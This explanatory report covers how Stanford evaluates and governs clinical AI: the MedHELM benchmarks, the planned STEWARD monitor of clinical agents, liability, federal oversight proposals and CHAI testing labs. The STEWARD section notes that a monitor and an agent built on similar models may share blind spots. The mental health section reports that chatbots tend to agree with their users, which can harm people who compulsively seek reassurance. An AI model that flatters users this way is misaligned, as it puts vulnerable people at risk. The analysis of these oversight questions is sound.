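The group chose ChatEHR's models partly on the basis of MedHELM, a set of benchmarks that Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) built with Shah as senior author. Language models had reached about 99% on some medical licensing questions, but Stanford HAI compared relying on exams to judging a driver by a written test. Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 medical tasks in five categories, then assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them, some using private Stanford records. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored as follows.

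| Category | Example of a task | Typical scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Drafting a reply to a patient | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Writing a discharge note | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | Matching patients to a study | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | Suggesting possible diagnoses | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | Sorting referrals | 0.53–0.63 |

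All nine models are now well out of date, so the ranking (DeepSeek R1 came first) is of little use. The gap between categories is more interesting. Bedi and colleagues suggest that models do worse on administrative work because they saw little of it in training. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. A billing code is either right or wrong, but three language models grade free text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a fluent answer with a few flaws can still score well.

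This AI jury agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the comparison used only 56 cases, and the jury's score had an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.69, so a larger comparison with human graders would be more convincing. The jury did worse than the clinicians on one of the two benchmarks, the one for writing notes from doctor-patient conversations. The three models on the jury were also among the nine being evaluated.

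The main problem with a benchmark is that its tasks are fixed in advance, and even a perfect grader would not solve that. When Shah and colleagues grouped the questions people typed into ChatEHR, they found 849 kinds of task. Only ten of the twenty most common matched a task in MedHELM. The group therefore also checks a sample of real sessions for errors and asks users to rate answers, though only about 5% of users do.

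Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who co-led a January 2026 report on clinical AI, has a related concern. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), which introduces the report, warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance leave out the uncertainty and missing information of everyday care. Chen's group has tried to make testing more realistic. Stanford HAI's *Stanford develops real world benchmarks for healthcare AI agents* describes a benchmark in which models had to retrieve patient data, order tests and prescribe drugs. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded about 70% of the time, and current models would presumably do much better.

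A high score on such a test is a good reason to try a model, but it cannot show whether the clinic has time to act on the model's answers, whether doctors catch its remaining mistakes, or whether patients end up healthier. A hospital has to compare care with and without the tool to find that out.

### STEWARD, a planned monitor for clinical agents

AI agents that recommend treatments on their own would make this monitoring harder, because clinicians cannot review recommendations as fast as the agents make them. Euan Ashley, a member of RAISE Health's council, co-leads a project with Akshay Chaudhari and Roxana Daneshjou to have another AI system do some of the checking. The system, called STEWARD, is meant for heart care (Vuong, 2026, *Project seeks to create oversight for AI use in healthcare*).

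STEWARD would first check whether the patient and the recommendation resemble those in clinical trials, using guidelines and past decisions where no trial applies. It would then check the facts behind the recommendation, such as medical history, dose and drug interactions. Finally, it would evaluate the agent's reasoning and give feedback. Ashley said that a case can have several right answers, so the team focuses on detecting the smaller number of wrong ones. One possible use is checking a change in drug dose.

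On September 30, 2026, Stanford Medicine announced $14.9 million for STEWARD from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research. That is about 30 times the maximum total for RAISE Health's first round of seed grants. STEWARD is still a plan, and the team has to run clinical studies and work with the FDA before it can protect patients.

Finding errors will probably be easier than making good recommendations, and the narrow focus on heart care helps. But if the monitor and the agent use similar models, they may miss the same errors, and neither can spot a mistake in the chart if both rely on the chart being correct. OpenAI is a partner in the project. If STEWARD is used to evaluate agents built on OpenAI's models, people with no stake in the result will need to test its claim to independence.

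### Two objections: cost and independence

Few hospitals have a data science team like Shah's. In a September 2026 podcast interview, Michelle Mello said that evaluating and monitoring AI is expensive and tricky, and that she found it hard to imagine every health care organization doing it without a legal requirement (Duff-Brown, 2026, *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*).

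Stanford has responded by sharing its methods. Callahan and colleagues published their framework and tools for other hospitals to use, and MedHELM's code is public. Running its benchmarks on one model cost between about $800 and $1,800 in 2025, which even a small hospital could afford. But a hospital must still pay people to interview patients, label test cases and notice when a tool stops working.

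AI companies would say their products save enough to cover these costs, and Mello thought this was probably true of some kinds. But a hospital needs a good evaluation to know which ones, and Stanford's experience with its own savings estimates shows how hard such an evaluation is. Shared monitoring looks more promising for small hospitals. Chaudhari hopes the FDA will recognize STEWARD as a tool that can serve as a framework for other monitoring systems, which could spare each hospital from designing its own.

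The other objection is that Shah's team helps to judge its own work. The team built ChatEHR, designed the tests and published the estimates of errors and savings. Shah and colleagues also describe a hospital's ability to build its own AI as potentially "the ultimate competitive moat", so Stanford has an institutional interest in ChatEHR's success.

There are some checks on this. The hospital's finance team created the method for estimating value, and executives made the final decision on the rollout. The team has also published unflattering results, including an early pilot in which only one in eight AI-drafted shift summaries for nurses was usable. But everyone involved works for Stanford, and the university's conflict-of-interest rules are mainly about professors' outside interests, not a hospital's interest in its own product. The team's impartiality will be tested more when it has to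 assess a company's rival to ChatEHR. An outside review of ChatEHR's errors and time savings would give other hospitals more reason to trust the numbers.

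## Law and outside oversight: Michelle Mello and the Coalition for Health AI

Stanford Health Care vets AI tools by choice. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of both law and health policy, told a House subcommittee in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption* (Mello, 2025) that US law does not require hospitals to vet these tools, and that most do little vetting before they start using one. She wants Congress to change this. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which Stanford Medicine helped to found, has tried to address the same problem with voluntary standards.

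### Mello's ties to Stanford's AI work

Mello has formal ties to HAI and to the hospital's ethics reviews, but apparently none to RAISE Health. Her 2025 testimony lists her as a faculty affiliate of HAI. She also co-leads HEAL-AI, the lab that does the ethics part of the FURM assessment, according to Stanford FSI's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care*. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law’s Michelle Mello Testifies Before the United States Senate* (2024) quotes her as saying that her team evaluates all AI tools proposed for Stanford Health Care.

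Her lab advises a committee of senior executives, which makes the decisions. Mello told the House that the lab's recommendations usually lead to better plans for monitoring a tool and training its users, rather than stopping the tool.

Mello is not on the RAISE Health council, and her closest connection to the initiative is the HAI policy workshop held during Health AI Week in 2025. She testified to the House in a personal capacity, so her proposals are not the official position of Stanford or RAISE Health.

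### Who can be sued after an injury

Mello's work on liability is mostly with Neel Guha, who was then studying for a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford. In Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI’s Role in Medicine* (2024), Guha described three kinds of lawsuit:

| What went wrong | Whom the patient sues | Usual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software that a hospital uses to manage care or operations makes an error | The hospital | Negligence |
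| A physician relies on a wrong prediction or recommendation | The physician and the developer | Malpractice against the physician, product liability against the developer |
| AI inside a surgical or implanted device fails | The physician, the hospital and the developer | Careless installation, maintenance or updating; poor design or inadequate warnings |

There is little case law behind these categories. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries. They had to include cases involving ordinary software and cases from outside health care. Their journal article on the same research, *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024), calls the signals from these cases "somewhat faint".

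One reason is that these cases are hard to prove. An injury may involve a developer, a data supplier, a hospital and several clinicians, and a patient's lawyer may be unable to show how the software reached its answer. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds that courts still have no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports Mello's point that a poor model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand. A lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

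Mello's slides in NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* include an invented case. A hospital introduces VitalSign, a tool that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses previously screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler, less accurate risk calculator. Mr. Park, who is recovering from surgery, has unusual baseline vital signs, and VitalSign sends no alert. By the time his nurse notices he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies despite appropriate treatment.

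Mr. Park's family could try to sue the nurse, the hospital and the developer. ACSH explains that a patient suing a physician must show that it was unreasonable to follow the tool, or to depart from it. If similar reasoning applies to the nurse, the family would have to show that a careful nurse would have watched him more closely even without an alert. If VitalSign had sounded an alarm and the nurse had dismissed it, they would have to show that dismissing it was unreasonable. The record of the alarm would help their case, though the nurse could point to any long history of false alarms.

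The developer would answer that VitalSign is better than what it replaced. Suppose the old calculator caught 60 of every 100 sepsis cases and VitalSign catches 80. If the calculator would have caught 5 of the 20 that VitalSign misses, those 5 patients are worse off after the switch, even though patients as a group are better off. Using both would catch 85. The hospital's decision to drop the old screening could then matter more than anything the nurse did. Mello asks in her slides whether the hospital should have told nurses to use VitalSign only as a supplement.

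### How contracts move the risk

In practice, the license between the hospital and the developer may decide who pays. Mello said in the 2024 Stanford Law School interview that developers increasingly add disclaimers and limits on their liability, and that hospitals have been slow to push back. If the VitalSign contract capped the developer's liability at the annual fee, the hospital could win its argument that the software was defective and still bear most of the cost. Mello told the House that such terms give developers little incentive to reveal their tools' weaknesses.

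She advises hospitals to bargain, because many vendors want their business and often their patient data. This is good advice for Stanford, whose name helps a vendor win other customers. A small rural hospital has much less to offer and may have no lawyer who knows what to ask for.

Mello also wants hospitals to take on more of the legal responsibility that now falls on physicians. Hospitals choose the tools and can test them, which doctors usually can't do. Making hospitals pay for more of the errors would give them a reason to vet tools carefully, but it could also lead hospitals with little money to avoid useful ones. Guha and Mello note that people could come to see a failure to adopt new tools as harmful, so avoiding AI may eventually carry legal risk too.

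### What to tell patients

A patient suing for malpractice may be able to add a claim for breach of informed consent if they were not told about an AI tool. In 2024 Mello advised hospitals to consider whether to disclose particular tools, and warned that doctors and patients may disagree about how much should be disclosed.

In many states, informed-consent law requires doctors to tell patients what a reasonable patient would consider important when deciding whether to accept a treatment. Doctors would probably have to disclose an AI recommendation to operate, but not the use of software that checks billing codes. Ambient scribes are a harder case because they record a private conversation but don't choose the treatment.

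In a July 2025 JAMA article, Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu examined the ethics of telling patients when AI is used in their care. In her House testimony that September, Mello cited surveys finding that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI and that only a third trust health care organizations to use it responsibly. The 60% figure comes from a Pew survey published in February 2023, before most patients had encountered these tools in a clinic, so it may not reflect current opinion. Patients who are uncomfortable with AI might still accept care if they knew it was being used.

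In Mello's interviews, patients saw the value of saving doctors time, but they asked where the information from a recorded visit goes, who keeps it and how it is used. A waiting-room notice that the clinic uses AI would not answer those questions. According to Duff-Brown, listening to patients changed Mello's mind about disclosure, presumably in favor of telling them more.

Disclosure is also a limited safeguard because patients cannot test a tool themselves. Mello told the House that the patients she interviews consistently expect their hospital to keep them safe.

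### Insurers and the 2025 policy workshop

Health insurers use AI too, especially in prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Hospitals use AI to write the requests and insurers use it to review them, an exchange Mello has called a "battle of the bots". People then argue over the cases where the two systems' results conflict. Lloyd Minor similarly complained to Dorman and Larsen in the Brunswick interview that insurers use AI to speed up denials and providers use it to contest them.

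Mello said in 2024 that insurers deny many requests and that about 90% of the denials are overturned. That rate presumably covers only denials that someone challenged. If patients and doctors challenged 10 of 100 denials and won 9, the other 91 would stand. AI could help patients by making appeals cheap enough to file every time, but it could also let insurers deny more requests. Stanford Medicine's *Michelle Mello on AI, Insurance Denials, and the Future of Health Policy* (2026) describes her as weighing faster approvals against bias, opacity and an "arms race" between denials and appeals.

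HAI held a closed-door workshop on this subject in June 2025. Armitage reports that participants discussed gaps in regulation, new ways to govern AI in coverage decisions, and what it means to keep a human "in the loop". They also considered how to balance better care against cost when the parties' incentives conflict. A human reviewer is an especially weak safeguard in coverage decisions if the insurer expects reviewers to decide cases quickly. Armitage reports no recommendations from the workshop.

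### Mental health chatbots

HAI held another private policy workshop in June 2026, this time on AI in mental health. Mello and three Stanford colleagues summarized it in HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* (2026). States had introduced more than 140 bills on the subject, while pending federal legislation focused narrowly on protecting minors.

The article describes a problem with definitions, because "mental health AI" can mean a general chatbot that someone turns to in a crisis, a companion bot playing a therapist, a wellness app, a model built for therapy, or software that writes a human therapist's notes. A law that bans human therapists from using AI to deliver psychotherapy does not stop people from asking a general chatbot for help. It may even push them toward one, leaving them with a less specialized tool and no clinician supervising it.

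Evaluation is also behind. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could harm someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps seeking reassurance. To regulate this, officials would need to know how often it happens, to whom and with what effect. But companies hold most of the conversations, and outside researchers have no established way to get them. Most tests also cover only one point in time, although the harm may come from months of use.

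Participants thought lawmakers could act quickly on transparency, crisis response, data protection and parental controls. These measures have broad support and already appear in many state laws. But they would not change the business model. A company that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to build a bot that is hard to leave. According to the article, the industry is unlikely to regulate itself without some reward for behaving responsibly.

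### Mello's case for a federal requirement

The Joint Commission, a private organization that inspects US hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI with CHAI in 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a governance committee, test AI tools on their own patients and monitor them continuously (OR Manager, 2025). The Joint Commission has since added a voluntary certification, which its leaders say can work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*).

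Hackensack Meridian Health, which had been refining its AI governance for years, was the first health system to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Its success is little evidence that a small clinic could do the same. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), and under the guidance each hospital should have executives with AI expertise and track errors, adverse events and bias over time.

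In her September 2026 podcast interview, Mello argued that voluntary programs leave oversight uneven, because the hospitals that join are mostly those that can afford to. She said the country cannot justify letting hospitals run AI tools with "very little vetting and no oversight" and face no regulatory consequences. She made one recommendation for federal legislation, which was probably close to the first proposal in her 2025 testimony, to require hospitals and insurers to show that they have an AI governance process that meets set standards.

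Hospitals must meet federal conditions to receive Medicare payments, and the Joint Commission already inspects them for compliance. Congress or the Medicare agency could add a condition that hospitals vet any AI tool affecting patient care before using it and have a plan to monitor it afterward. Mello compares this to the requirement that institutions doing federally funded research on people show that a review board protects the participants. The condition would apply to the hospital's process, so regulators would not need to rewrite it for every new model.

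A requirement alone would add to poor hospitals' costs, so Mello also asked Congress to adapt Medicare and Medicaid payments to help cover AI tools and their monitoring. Her other proposals were mandatory disclosure by developers, public funding for independent research and wider powers for the FDA, whose medical device law dates from 1976. The payment proposal matters most for fairness, because without it a small hospital might meet the rule on paper with a committee that rarely looks at data, or give up on AI.

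Some critics doubt that federal rules would help. In KFF's *AI* (2026), Joe Grogan argues that the wrong kind of regulation may be a bigger threat than too little. Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) includes a warning that top-down regulation may be too slow for some kinds of progress, though it also says that hospital-by-hospital review costs more than some hospitals can pay. Mello accepts that bad rules can hold back innovation, but she thinks the main problem is that hospitals are not adopting existing tools, partly because doctors and patients don't trust them. She therefore thinks oversight would increase the use of AI. Her argument is plausible for tools that influence treatment but less convincing for AI scribes and billing software, which have spread widely without such rules.

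The Trump administration, by contrast, halted the Biden administration's early steps toward regulating health care AI, and its July 2025 plan favored deregulation, Healthcare Dive reported. By September 2026 clinical AI was a top priority for the Medicare agency, according to Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*, but questions about evidence, safety and human oversight remained open. In October the federal health IT office cut 14 of its certification criteria for health software and revised seven to make certification easier (Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Mello's requirement would probably need Congress to push for it.

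### CHAI and the testing laboratories

CHAI had nearly 3,000 member organizations by September 2025, including health systems, technology companies and patient groups. It cannot compel them to follow its guidance, but the guidance could acquire legal force because courts judge malpractice against the standard of care, meaning what a competent clinician would do. At CHAI's summit at Stanford in June 2025, its chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the coalition was excited to start defining that standard for a future with AI. A patient's lawyer could cite a CHAI document to argue that a hospital fell short of the standard.

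The Coalition for Health AI's most ambitious idea is a network of laboratories that test AI products for everyone. Nigam Shah co-wrote a 2024 proposal in JAMA for a national network. Small hospitals would benefit most, since they could consult a laboratory's results instead of building a data science team.

A laboratory would test a developer's model on data representing a particular region's patients, because a model trained on patients in Boston may do worse elsewhere. It would then report the results in a standard format that CHAI compares to an ingredient or nutrition label. Anderson told Axios (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*, 2024) that the laboratories should have no "commercial entanglements" with the vendors whose models they test.

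Mello's testimony shows how a hospital could use such a label. Suppose the label showed that a scribe makes more errors when a visit covers more than two health problems, when a third person is in the room or when the patient has an Indian accent. The hospital could tell clinicians to check those notes with special care, and then study whether they catch the mistakes. A general instruction to "review the draft" is much less useful to a busy doctor.

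Central testing would not replace local reviews like Stanford's, because laboratory tests cannot show whether a particular ward has the staff to act on a model's alerts. Mello made a related point when she told the Senate in 2024 that design standards for cars do not prevent accidents without safe roads, licensed drivers and traffic rules (Stanford FSI, *Michelle Mello Testifies Before U.S. Senate on AI in Health Care*).

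Critics also worry about who would control the laboratories. Large health systems have the patient data and expertise to run them, and large technology companies can afford to help write the standards. These organizations could set tests that favor their own products and are expensive for start-ups to pass. In Podnosis' *The future of health AI*, Anderson and CHAI's chief operating officer, Michael Pencina, rejected the idea that big companies could use the laboratories to stifle start-ups. They also said both local providers and the federal government must help oversee health care AI.

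Anderson's independence rule addresses part of the objection, since it would stop a laboratory from approving a business partner's product. As Anderson described it, though, the rule covers ties to the vendor under test but not to that vendor's rivals. A health system that builds its own AI, as Stanford does with ChatEHR, could have no connection to a start-up and still gain if the start-up failed. CHAI could reduce this risk by barring laboratories from testing products that compete with their owners' products, publishing the test methods and fees, and letting developers appeal to an outside reviewer.
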